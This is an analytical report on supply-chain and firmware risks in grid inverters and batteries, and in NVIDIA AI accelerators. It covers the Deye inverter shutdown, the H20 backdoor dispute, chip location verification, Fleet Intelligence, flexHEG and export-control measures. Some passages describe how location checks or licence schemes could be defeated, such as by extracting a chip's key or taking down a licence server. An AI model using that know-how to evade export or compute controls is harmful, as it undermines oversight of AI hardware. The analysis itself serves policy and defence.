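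Buyers also may not know whose firmware they have. Some manufacturers sell unbranded inverters that other companies sell under their own names. A US integrator, a company that assembles the full system, may write the site's software but buy inverters and battery controllers from China. Its supply contract often forbids it to inspect or reverse-engineer them. Idaho National Laboratory still prefers domestic integrators because they control the communications software, but they can't vouch for firmware they aren't allowed to examine.

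Losing the supplier's remote connection is usually less serious than an attacker taking it over. In 2022 an attack on the satellite company Viasat cut remote communications to more than 5,800 wind turbines. Ransomware attacks also forced two turbine makers, Nordex and Vestas, and a maintenance company to switch off remote monitoring for several days. In all of these incidents, the turbines could still generate power.

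### Parts with firmware and parts without

The remote risk from a Chinese-made part depends on what is inside it. A plain transformer is wire wound around a metal core, so nobody can send it a command, though it can be badly made or a supplier can refuse to deliver it. Newer transformers may have networked monitors or motorised parts that adjust the voltage, and those need the same scrutiny as any other computer.

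| Part | Firmware and a network link? | What a remote attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Battery cells | No | Nothing directly |
| Plain transformer | No | Nothing directly |
| Manual circuit breaker | No | Nothing directly |
| Digital protection relay | Often | Disconnect healthy equipment or fail to disconnect faulty equipment |
| Battery controller | Yes, but it can work in isolation | Hide a fault or weaken the cells' protection |
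| Power conversion system | Yes | Stop or reverse the flow of power |
| Site controller | Yes | Send harmful commands to the whole site |

Idaho National Laboratory's *Supply Chain Security Considerations* ranks the power conversion system, battery controller and inverters as the priorities within a battery. Public debate often concentrates on the cells because they are the expensive part, a focus the report calls misplaced. The record of accidental fires also supports these priorities, since failures of the cell material have become less common and controls and power conversion equipment now cause most of the serious fires.

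The battery controller can work without outside communications, but the power conversion system needs to receive instructions on when to charge and discharge. A controller on the site can send those instructions, so this need does not by itself justify a permanent link to the manufacturer.

### The Deye shutdown

The clearest public case of inverters being disabled after sale involves Deye, a Chinese manufacturer. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, an IT blog post, dates the shutdown to November 15, 2024. The inverters' screens displayed a message that the units could not be used in Pakistan, the United States or the United Kingdom, with a contact for each country. Owners in Canada, Panama and Costa Rica also reported that their inverters had stopped working.

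The background was a dispute over sales rights. Deye makes inverters for Sol-Ark, a US brand that reportedly had exclusive rights to sell them in the United States from 2018. Other sellers had imported Deye-branded units anyway. Four days after the shutdown, EG4 Electronics (2024) and its partner Luxpowertek, which also sell inverters in the US, noted in a statement that the messages on customers' screens referred to exclusivity agreements.

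Deye told the German technology news site heise online (*Photovoltaics*) that only a few inverters had shown the message, all of them in the United States, and that it had not remotely controlled them. It said its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised and automatically display the warning if the check fails. Deye described this as a safety measure against units without UL certification, the US safety approval. Sol-Ark told the same site that it had no control over Deye's actions and that the affected units were not Sol-Ark products. Sol-Ark offered the owners replacements at a reduced price.

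Even if Deye's denial is true and no employee sent a command that day, Deye had built the check and decided which units would fail it. BornCity inferred from Sol-Ark's statement that inverters without an internet connection kept working, which would mean that the cloud link played a part. If the check ran entirely inside the inverter, unplugging the network cable would not have helped. In both cases, the manufacturer's firmware could disable the inverter against the owner's wishes.

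The number of affected units is uncertain because "a few" is Deye's own count. A commenter on BornCity's post described 16 days without power or water at a house in Costa Rica before Deye supplied an unlock code, but nobody appears to have verified that account. The shutdown itself is better supported. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created, stated in November 2025 that Deye had disabled several inverters during a contract dispute, according to The Washington Post's *Chinese-made solar inverters could be weaponized against U.S., experts say* (2025).

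Nothing in these accounts suggests that the Chinese government was involved or that anyone meant to harm the grid. Deye acted openly, for a commercial reason, and the inverters displayed an explanation. But a supplier under orders to cause damage could use the same kind of check without showing a message.

An intruder might also be able to use the supplier's access. *60 Hurts per Second*, by the security company Bitdefender, reported flaws in the platforms that Deye and Solarman use to manage solar equipment. Bitdefender estimated that the platforms managed equipment with a total capacity of 195 gigawatts, though an attacker would not necessarily have been able to switch all of it off at once.

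### Attacks on solar and wind sites

The confirmed attacks on renewable energy sites did not come through inverter makers. In December 2025, attackers struck heat and power plants in Poland and the management systems of wind and solar sites. *Cybersecurity Priorities for America's Solar & Storage Industry*, from the US solar trade association SEIA, reports that the attackers destroyed some devices in the field but did not affect generation.

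Sadot (2026), in *The real cybersecurity debate around Chinese inverters is only just beginning*, says that the attackers in Poland got into 30 solar plants through flaws in VPNs, the encrypted connections staff use to log in remotely. In Denmark in 2023, attackers used flaws in Zyxel network gateways. Sadot, who founded the solar security company SolarDefend, argues that a ban on Chinese inverters would have stopped neither attack. Under a ban, more than 300 gigawatts of Chinese inverters would remain in service across Europe, and many Western models contain Chinese modems and processors.

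This is a good argument for securing remote logins first, but a weaker one for no longer worrying about suppliers. A government that could switch off a rival's inverters would probably save that ability for a war, so the absence of attacks in peacetime is little evidence that the ability doesn't exist. Robert M. Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, told The Washington Post that he had seen no evidence of Chinese plans to hack inverters at US plants. He also pointed to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese military operation that US agencies say broke into water and electricity systems to prepare for later disruption.

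### How much of the equipment is Chinese?

Idaho National Laboratory states that 90% of inverters "are made in or source parts from" China, so a European inverter with a Chinese modem could count towards the 90%. The laboratory's two-page summary, *Battery Energy Storage System (BESS) Supply Chain Analysis*, shortens this to inverters "made in or sourced from" China, which sounds much more like a share of finished products.

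Its other well-known figure, 69.4%, is the Chinese share of 517 power conversion system models on California's lists of approved equipment. About 359 of the models are Chinese and about 22 are from the United States. The laboratory assumes that other states buy a similar mix, since California has the most batteries and manufacturers want to be on its lists. But a count of models gives the same weight to a product that sold ten units as to one that sold ten thousand.

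The International Energy Agency's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) looks at factory capacity. Strider Technologies, a research company, surveyed US utilities and gave its results to The Washington Post.

| Figure | What it measures | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (Idaho National Laboratory) | Inverters made in China or with Chinese parts | Whether the Chinese part has firmware |
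| 69.4% (Idaho National Laboratory) | Models of power conversion system in California's lists | Sales or installed capacity |
| About 80% (IEA) | China's share of world capacity to make solar and battery inverters in 2025 | What any one country buys |
| More than 85% (Strider) | Surveyed US utilities that use inverters from companies with ties to the Chinese state or military | How many such inverters each utility has |

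Strider's survey covers utilities that produce only 12% of US electricity. Arizona's utility regulator was much less concerned. Its vice chair, Nick Myers, called the issue a "nothingburger" after an inquiry found that the state's utilities used few or none of the inverters in question. Both results can be correct, because a utility with a single Chinese inverter would count towards Strider's 85%.

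The Idaho report lists twelve common suppliers of large three-phase inverters in the United States. This list may be more useful for AI campuses than the more quoted parts of the report, because large batteries mostly use three-phase inverters. Only three of the suppliers, Sungrow, Huawei and Ginlong Solis, are Chinese, and Huawei decided to leave the US inverter market in 2019. The others include Siemens, SMA, Schneider and Hitachi. Chinese parts are probably common in their products too, but these companies write or commission the firmware and hold the signing keys.

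### The 3 GW estimate

In April 2025, *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (Davidson, Müller-Mienack and colleagues, 2025) examined how many inverters an attacker would need in order to disturb Europe's grid. The consultancy DNV produced the report for SolarPower Europe, the solar industry's trade association. The report found that an attack on 3 gigawatts of inverter capacity could have "significant implications" for the power system, according to PV Tech's *'Rogue' devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe* (2025).

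Generation and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. If a lot of generation disappears at once, the grid's frequency falls, and equipment may disconnect to protect itself. Grid operators in continental Europe therefore keep about 3 gigawatts of fast reserve, enough to cover the sudden loss of two very large power stations, which is the largest loss they plan for.

Three gigawatts is therefore a threshold for trouble, but losing that much power would not automatically cause a blackout across the continent. The attacker would have to stop the inverters almost simultaneously, before operators could bring in other plants, and while the inverters were producing power. If solar panels were running at 30% of their capacity, the attacker would need to control 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10 gigawatts of inverters to remove 3 gigawatts of output. At night, switching off solar inverters would remove almost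 no power.

Batteries need less capacity than solar inverters to have the same effect on the grid because they can switch from discharging to charging, and they can do so at night. If 1.5 gigawatts of batteries went from full discharge to full charge, the grid would lose 1.5 gigawatts of supply and gain 1.5 gigawatts of demand, a change of 3 gigawatts.

Several companies have enough equipment installed. SolarPower Europe's *New report* says that more than a dozen manufacturers, Western and non-Western, each control more than 3 gigawatts. The European Solar Manufacturing Council's *Restrict remote access of PV inverters from high risk vendors* cites DNV for the claim that Huawei and Sungrow alone have remote access to 168 gigawatts in Europe. The council represents European manufacturers that compete with both companies, but if the figure is right, the 10 gigawatts in the example would be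 about 6% of that capacity.

The list includes Western companies, so the estimate applies equally to a criminal who breaks into a European manufacturer and a Chinese company acting on orders. An unnamed European inverter maker told PV Tech that inverter companies could switch off the grid if they wanted to.

### The reports of undocumented radios

On May 14, 2025, Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in Chinese inverters. The story, which TechCentral republished, relied on two unnamed people who said the experts found the devices while taking apart grid equipment to check its security. Only one of the two said that experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months.

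Utilities normally use firewalls to stop inverters from communicating directly with China. A hidden radio with its own cellular connection could bypass the firewall, and someone might use it to switch off the inverter or change its settings.

The Reuters story left out most of what a reader would need to judge it. The sources would not name the manufacturers or say how many radios the experts had found, and Reuters could not establish how many inverters they had examined. Readers therefore can't tell whether the experts found radios in most of those inverters or in very few. Reuters also did not report whether any of the radios had ever communicated with anyone.

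Bruce Schneier, a prominent writer on computer security, made this objection two days later in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025). He called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more detail and credible named sources. One of his readers suggested a harmless explanation: manufacturers often save money by using the same general-purpose chip in many products, and that chip may include a radio that a particular product doesn't need. Another reader pointed out that a cellular radio in the United States would have to connect through a US phone network, which could detect it. Either idea would be easy to test if the sources had named a model.

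The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "distorting and smearing China's infrastructure achievements" but did not address the devices. The US Department of Energy neither confirmed nor denied the discoveries. It said manufacturers often failed to disclose and document what their products could do, and that the undisclosed functions might not be malicious. The department was working to improve disclosure, partly through software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the software components in a product. An SBOM might reveal the software that operates a radio, but buyers would need a similar list of hardware to be sure of finding the radio itself.

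Later warnings have added little evidence. In late 2025, 52 Republican lawmakers cited the Reuters story in a letter calling for import restrictions. By December, The Washington Post wrote that Reuters had "revealed" unauthorised devices in inverters connected to the grid, although the original account was less definite and came from two anonymous people. The Post's long article did not name a manufacturer or model with a hidden radio. In July 2026, US regulators restricted new foreign-made inverters after security agencies cited cyber risks, as Miller (2026) reported in *FCC blocks new foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots over national security*. The restrictions show that officials take the danger seriously, but a published examination of a device would be stronger evidence.

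The Reuters report is plausible and comes from a careful news agency, but it remains an allegation. It gives buyers a good reason to open and inspect equipment, though it doesn't support the claim that Chinese inverters in general contain hidden radios.

### Gladstone AI's claims about datacenters

Gladstone AI, a US company that advises the government on AI risks, warned in *America's Superintelligence Project* (April 2025) that many critical datacenter components come mostly or entirely from China and that some have waiting lists of several years. If an attack destroyed such a component, China could delay the replacement. Gladstone also described an attack costing about $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion datacenter for six months to a year.

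Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the company's founders, relied heavily on conversations with unnamed security officials and datacenter staff. They removed the details of the $20,000 attack from the public version. That was a responsible choice if the attack works, but it means outsiders cannot check the price or the damage.

The claim about supply is easier to accept than the claim about cheap sabotage, because buyers know how long they wait for a transformer and where it comes from. Supply risk also applies to parts without firmware, since a government can hold back a transformer at the port without any remote access to it. But long waiting lists and Chinese factories are not evidence that anyone has hidden a backdoor in the equipment, and Gladstone's public report named no power product with one.

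### How much carries over to a datacenter

An AI campus buys the same kind of large battery as a utility, so the account of controllers, cloud links and supplier updates applies to it almost unchanged. The supply figures are less relevant inside the building because they cover solar and storage equipment, while servers normally depend on UPS units from a different group of makers. The cloud flaws in Smart-UPS units are more relevant there, although those units are smaller than the ones an AI datacenter would use.

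The 3 gigawatt threshold matters little for a single campus. A large grid can absorb the loss of one battery, but a campus that runs on its own generators may not. If the site needs 300 megawatts and depends on a 100 megawatt battery to balance its generators, losing that battery could shut down the servers. At a campus with a reliable grid connection, the same failure might go unnoticed until the next outage. Regular tests under load would reveal a failed battery, but not firmware that waits for a particular date or command.

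A large datacenter operator is unlikely to be caught in a dispute like Deye's with unauthorised sellers, because it buys directly and has lawyers, but its equipment could still contain the same mechanism. Before signing a contract, the operator can ask whether a battery or inverter ever checks for authorisation, what happens if the check fails, and who can override it. Staff can then disconnect the supplier's link during acceptance tests and see what stops working.

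A campus's batteries are also easier to inspect than a utility's equipment in thousands of homes, because they stand in one fenced yard. Engineers can open a sample of the cabinets and scan for unexpected radio signals. The scan would miss a radio that stays silent until someone needs it, so the physical inspection matters more.

Switching suppliers may be affordable where alternatives exist. A security expert who had testified to the US-China commission told The Washington Post that US buyers could not get all this equipment elsewhere. The IEA found that European factories could make about 95 gigawatts of inverters a year, slightly more than the region's demand, though not always the right models. Inverters for large projects cost about $13 per kilowatt more in major EU markets than in China, or roughly $1.3 million more for a 100 megawatt battery, which is very little next to the cost of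 an AI campus. A buyer who switched would still need to ask where the control electronics came from and negotiate the right to inspect their firmware, because many supply contracts now forbid such inspection.

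## Nvidia's control of AI chip firmware

NVIDIA makes most of the world's AI chips, and many AI companies have written their software for them. A buyer who distrusts NVIDIA therefore has fewer options than an inverter buyer, who can switch to another maker for a little more money. NVIDIA also signs the chips' firmware. This control worries the Chinese government, whose companies have bought many of the chips, while some US lawmakers want NVIDIA to use it to catch smugglers.

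### The processors inside an accelerator

An accelerator does its arithmetic on thousands of small computing units, which run the customer's programs. Several ordinary processors manage the rest of the chip and run only NVIDIA's firmware.

In recent Nvidia accelerators, a small security processor starts first. It contains the root of trust and checks the signature on the next piece of firmware. Another processor controls the clock speed and power draw. The GPU System Processor (GSP) does most of the management, including preparing the chip's memory, handling errors and setting up the queues through which programs submit work.

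Some of this firmware is stored on a memory chip on the accelerator's circuit board. The GSP's firmware comes with NVIDIA's driver, the software that lets the server's operating system use the accelerator, and the driver loads it at startup. An operator who installs a new driver therefore usually installs new firmware too.

Malicious GSP firmware could in principle copy a model's weights, alter the model's results or stop the chip from working. It could also read part of the server's main memory, unless the operator had restricted the chip's access. A thief would still need a way to get the weights out of the datacenter. Confidential computing, which protects cloud customers from the company running the server, relies on NVIDIA's firmware, so it doesn't protect them from NVIDIA.

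In 2022 NVIDIA published the source code for the kernel part of its Linux driver, which operators can now inspect, modify and build themselves. The GSP's firmware is still a binary without public source code, and NVIDIA's accelerators have no equivalent of OpenBMC. An operator can record the firmware file's hash, compare it with other customers' hashes or delay installing a new version, but cannot replace the file with its own firmware.

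NVIDIA's consumer graphics cards began to require signed firmware in 2014. Without the right files from NVIDIA, Nouveau, an independent open-source driver written by volunteers, could not raise many of the new cards above their slow startup speed.

NVIDIA has also used firmware to restrict what its customers do. In February 2021 it released a consumer graphics card, the RTX 3060, that ran at about half speed when it detected software mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. NVIDIA announced the limit openly and said buyers could not remove it because the driver, chip and firmware checked one another. Within weeks, NVIDIA accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit. The case shows that a chipmaker can enforce rules about use after a sale, and that its own mistakes can undo them.

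### Signing an update and delivering it

Holding the signing key does not connect NVIDIA to its customers' chips. Accelerators can train and run models without a link to NVIDIA, and some datacenters keep them off the internet.

If a government ordered NVIDIA to disable every accelerator in another country, NVIDIA could sign firmware that did so. At an isolated site, someone would have to bring the file in and install it, and the operators would presumably hear of the order and refuse. An operator whose servers automatically install drivers from NVIDIA's online repository would not have that chance, because it lets NVIDIA deliver updates as well as sign them.

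Operators can refuse updates only temporarily, because newer AI software eventually requires a newer driver. Isolation also doesn't protect against harmful code that was already in the firmware when the chip arrived. Such code could activate on a set date or when a particular kind of program runs, without any message from outside. To rule it out, an operator would have to inspect the chip and its firmware, which NVIDIA's customers mostly can't do.

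### The dispute over the H20

NVIDIA designed the H20 chip for Chinese datacenters to comply with US export limits. The United States blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain whether the H20 had a backdoor, a hidden means of access. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*, the regulator also demanded documents.

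The regulator based its public case on American sources and published no examination of an H20. It noted that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry location tracking, and said that unnamed American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. The lawmakers' proposal did exist, but it called for adding tracking, which suggests that its sponsors did not think the chips already had it.

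NVIDIA denied the allegation and set out its position in August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post by its chief security officer, David Reber. Reber argued that NVIDIA's chips do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. The post lists MRI machines, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the systems that use the company's chips. A secret shutdown function in all of them would be dangerous no matter who was meant to control it.

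Reber's main example was the Clipper chip of the 1990s. The US government wanted makers of telephone equipment to include this encryption chip, whose keys the government could obtain. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. Reber concluded that built-in access creates a central weakness and destroys users' trust. Briefly's *Nvidia Says AI Chips Don't Have Kill Switch* quotes Reber calling built-in backdoors and kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

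This is a good argument against putting a backdoor in a chip, but it doesn't prove that the H20 has none. NVIDIA did not release the firmware's source code or an independent audit with the post. Both sides also had an interest in the dispute, since NVIDIA wanted to sell the H20 and Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy more domestic chips.

Neither side published technical evidence, so the allegation remains unproven, and it is also hard to disprove. Attestation could show that an accelerator is running the firmware NVIDIA released, which helps a buyer who trusts NVIDIA but fears tampering by a third party. It would not resolve the Chinese regulator's distrust of NVIDIA itself, because a backdoor in the official firmware would pass attestation.

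Western buyers of Chinese inverters have much the same problem as Chinese buyers of Nvidia chips. In both cases, a foreign company signs code that the buyer cannot read, and that company's government is a rival of the buyer's country. The Chinese regulator's worry was as reasonable as that of the inverters' critics, though it had weaker evidence. The critics can at least point to Deye inverters that would not run.

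NVIDIA could narrow the disagreement by letting the Chinese government examine its firmware's source code, as Microsoft agreed to do with Windows in 2003, and by providing a way to confirm that this code produces the firmware on the chip. This would expose trade secrets and would not cover the hardware, but it would give Chinese engineers evidence to examine beyond NVIDIA's denial.

### How a chip could prove where it is

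Smugglers have moved restricted AI chips to China through other countries, and location verification is one proposed way to catch them. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, calls it a key proposal for strengthening export controls. The usual method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message.

A trusted server sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and returns the signature. The signature identifies the chip, and because the number is new, nobody can reuse an old answer. The server then converts the delay between sending the number and receiving the reply into a maximum distance to the chip.

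Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A round trip covers the distance twice, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometres between the two ends. If a company says its chips are in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and one of them responds to a server in Singapore in 2 milliseconds over fibre, that chip can be no more than 200 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a response from there would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre, or 17 over a perfect radio link at the speed of light.

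A chip's reply cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves little, because a smuggler may have delayed it or the network may be congested. Each millisecond that the chip spends computing its signature adds 100 kilometres to its estimated maximum distance. Regulators would need several measurements and servers fairly close to the chips.

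Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country, but not the building. This is a reasonable compromise for export controls, because the regulator learns whether a chip has left Malaysia, for example, without learning exactly where the company keeps it.

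*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies the chip's private key as the weak point. Someone who extracted the key could put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would respond promptly to the location check while the real chip ran in China. A smuggler could also leave the chip offline. The check would then show only that the chip had stopped responding, and someone would have to visit the site to find out whether it was broken, in storage or gone.

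### NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring software

NVIDIA already has a free tool, now named Fleet Intelligence, that can report on chips in the field. The company announced it in December 2025 as an optional service that customers install themselves, and repeated that its chips have no tracking hardware or kill switches. The service became generally available in May 2026.

The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server and enrols it with a token. The agent then sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud, where the operator can view the whole fleet on a dashboard. According to NVIDIA (2026), these readings cover the accelerators' power, temperature, speed, memory use and errors, as well as the processor, disk and network. *Usage*, NVIDIA's guide to the agent's commands, states that the agent can also read the operating system version, the network interfaces and an identifying number for the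 machine.

The list does not include the customer's models or training data. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the operator can shorten. But a year of these readings would show how many chips a company has and when it uses them most, and a rival who saw them could probably tell when a large training run had started.

Fleet Intelligence also checks firmware by attestation, either daily or on demand. The agent sends the accelerator's signed report to an NVIDIA service, which compares it with the values NVIDIA expects. At the general release, NVIDIA supported the check on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper. Owners of the H20, the Hopper chip at the centre of the backdoor dispute, therefore could not use the check, although it would not have settled the dispute.

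#### Can it issue commands?

NVIDIA says the agent is read-only and cannot change an accelerator's settings. Customers can check this in the agent's source code, which NVIDIA has published, and they can save a sample of its output to see what it would send. They can also remove a machine from the service with one command, which stops the agent from exporting data. For sites without a network connection, the agent can write its readings to a file.

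An intruder in NVIDIA's cloud could therefore learn a lot about customers' fleets, but should not be able to switch anything off. A malicious version of the agent is the larger danger. The agent runs as a permanent service on every enrolled server, and installing it requires administrator rights. If attackers added their own code to an update, as happened with SolarWinds, the new version could change the servers as well as read from them.

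#### From optional service to condition of sale

Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software could also estimate a chip's location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* explained that it would do so by measuring the delay in messages between a customer's system and NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA had shown the feature only in private and had not formally confirmed it. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* described the feature's accuracy as similar to estimating a computer's location from its internet address.

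The dashboard's location labels are no use for catching smugglers, because customers assign their own machines to "compute zones", such as a datacenter or a country. A dishonest customer could assign a server in Shenzhen to Malaysia. A reliable location check requires the accelerator to sign its responses. The signed firmware check excluded Hopper in May, so location checks on those chips may depend on software that the owner could alter.

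On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. NVIDIA said the tool lets them verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US office that enforces export controls. NVIDIA will also continue to visit customers' sites. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 accelerators at the time, fewer than some single AI campuses contain.

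NVIDIA was under political pressure. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to a Senate committee about export controls three days later. NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement.

The service remains optional for most customers, but some now have to accept it if they want NVIDIA's chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which sells NVIDIA systems in Malaysia, said the company would gladly adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Rudometkin was more worried that new US export rules would slow business with honest buyers.

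The agent is visible software that the owner installs and can remove, so NVIDIA's new policy does not directly contradict its case against kill switches. But the policy weakens the claim that owners consent to the agent, because NVIDIA can refuse to sell more chips to a neocloud that removes it, even though the neocloud's existing chips may still work.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location verification a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to impose this condition and required exporters to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with. It did not require a way to switch chips off. A separate proposal from a US lawmaker that year went further by including restrictions on starting the chips, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI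 GPUs*.

The bill's strictest option is a "ping", which would require an accelerator to signal its location over a network connection when it comes online. By mid-November 2026 the bill had not become law, but it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill.

The chip industry opposes the tracking requirements. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". One of the bill's sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, later told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's staff had privately said the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) adds that the staff never put this in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's questions.

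Foster has an interest in showing that the bill is practical, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But NVIDIA announced two weeks later that its own tool could verify location, which made the claim of infeasibility much harder to defend. It remains doubtful whether the method would work against smugglers with the money and skill to extract a key.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

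A location check does not show what a chip is doing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a more ambitious design, flexHEG, that would let an AI developer prove how it uses its chips without revealing its models. A country could show, for example, that it had kept a training run below an agreed size.

The design adds a "guarantee processor" to an accelerator to monitor the chip's work and check it against a set of rules. A secure enclosure protects the accelerator and the guarantee processor from tampering. The simpler kind of enclosure only shows that someone has opened it, which is enough to verify past use. To guarantee that future use follows the rules, the enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently before an intruder could get around them.

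In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, so it can block forbidden work without relying on the accelerator's own firmware. Petrie and Aarne suggest building this version into the network card, because another company might be able to do so without NVIDIA's help.

The rules would need updating as AI changes. FlexHEG would accept an update only if enough of the chosen parties signed it. For a treaty, these parties could include rival governments. The code would also be open source, so each party could look for backdoors before signing.

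Requiring several signatures makes it much harder to steal enough keys to sign an update. Suppose an update needs three of five keys, and each key independently has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year. The chance that thieves get at least three is about 10 × 0.01³, or 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. The thefts would not be fully independent if all five parties stored their keys in the same type of device, and an urgent repair would have to wait for three signatures.

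Petrie and Aarne estimate that building flexHEG into all the leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in advanced AI work. Work begun in December 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale use by 2027, which explains their interest in parts that engineers could add to existing accelerators.

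A firmware update would be faster. Petrie and Aarne describe one that would require an accelerator to receive occasional licences from its maker or a regulator to keep working. These licences could reach the chip over a network, or staff could carry them in as signed files. But the chipmaker would have to cooperate, and an attacker with physical access can sometimes defeat a signature check by disturbing the chip's power supply.

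| Mechanism | Network connection | Could it stop a chip? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | Needed to report to NVIDIA | No, according to NVIDIA | In use, and soon a requirement for non-US neoclouds |
| Chip Security Act | Needed for the ping option | Not required as introduced | Under consideration in the Senate in mid-November |
| Firmware licences | Useful, but staff could carry licences in | Yes | Proposal |
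| FlexHEG | Not needed for every rule | Yes, in the stronger version | Research design |

NVIDIA's November 2026 plan against smuggling relies on software and site visits instead of a new processor of this kind.

### Can such a channel be safe?

A channel is easiest to defend as safe when it only sends reports. An accelerator can answer location checks without accepting commands, and its operator can route the messages through a separate computer that blocks all other traffic. If a chip stops answering, the regulator can send an inspector while the chip keeps working. An attacker who broke into the location service could learn roughly where chips are or hide that some are missing, but could not shut the chips down.

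Such a channel also adds little to the power NVIDIA already has through the firmware it signs, which would be the greater concern if NVIDIA were malicious. Alternatives such as in-person inspection have drawbacks too, because inspectors who walk through a datacenter see far more than a delay measurement reveals.

Critics can reply that the channel would not stay so limited. A firmware update could make chips that report their location also stop working in a prohibited country, and a government that had already obtained location reporting would be tempted to ask for this too. Every accelerator would also contain new code that handles outside messages, and the BMC cases show that such code often has serious flaws. The location records alone would be valuable to a foreign military because they would show roughly where a country keeps its AI chips.

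Foreign buyers may turn away from American chips before it is clear whether the critics are right. The Chinese regulator cited American tracking proposals as a reason to suspect the H20 before any of them had become law. If other countries react the same way, they may buy from suppliers that the United States cannot influence, and tracking would then cover a smaller share of the world's computing power.

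The case for reporting is fairly good, particularly if the code is open and can't shut anything down. Remote disabling is much harder to justify because, as Reber argued, anyone who stole the authority to use it could stop hospitals' machines as well as smugglers'. FlexHEG reduces that danger by requiring multiple signatures, but there is no comparable protection if one company holds the only key.

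If chips need licences that expire, an attacker can disable them without stealing a key, by stopping the service that issues the licences. Suppose each chip renews its licence every 30 days, on the day it expires, with renewals spread evenly. A three-day outage would stop 10% of the chips. With 90-day licences, only about 3% would stop, but a smuggled chip would keep running for an average of 45 days instead of 15. Renewing ten days early would keep honest operators' chips running through a ten-day outage, but would also give smugglers a little more time.

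## Government limits on remote access and foreign firmware

Chip licences would give a regulator a new way to switch hardware off, whereas governments have mostly tried to reduce the number of outsiders who could switch off power equipment. They can do this by restricting where a device comes from, what it can connect to, or how its maker builds and repairs it.

Governments can restrict equipment by origin, which keeps out all of a supplier's products, including harmless ones. They can restrict connections, which lets owners keep the equipment but requires them to close a route into it. They can also set process rules that require every maker, wherever it is based, to look for flaws and fix them. The four main measures in the United States and Europe combine these approaches differently. One comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator.

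| Measure | What it restricts | Effect on the supplier's firmware control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC inverter listing | Origin, for grid inverters that can communicate | None for models already authorised | In force since July 28 |
| Executive Order 14421 | Origin and foreign control, after a government finding | Foreign firmware can be a reason to block a purchase | Signed, with rules due by December 24 |
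| Lithuania's electricity law | Remote control from hostile states | None | In force for new and existing sites |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Process | The supplier keeps it and must use it to fix flaws | Reporting duties in force, most others from December 2027 |

### The FCC's inverter listing

Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, because they can interfere with radio signals. This gives the FCC power over products that have little to do with telephones. It keeps a Covered List of equipment that US security agencies consider an unacceptable security risk, and listed equipment cannot receive a new authorisation. The early entries covered particular companies, such as Huawei and Kaspersky. Since December 2025 the FCC has also listed whole categories of foreign-made products, starting with drones and then routers.

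The FCC added foreign-made power inverters to its Covered List on July 28, 2026. Its *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes a finding by a group of US agencies that remote connectivity could let foreign firms "turn off the inverters", collect data or help foreign governments spy. The agencies were also worried that the United States had no secure domestic supply. They applied the listing to inverters made in any foreign country, whatever the producer's nationality, so inverters made in Germany are treated the same as those made in China.

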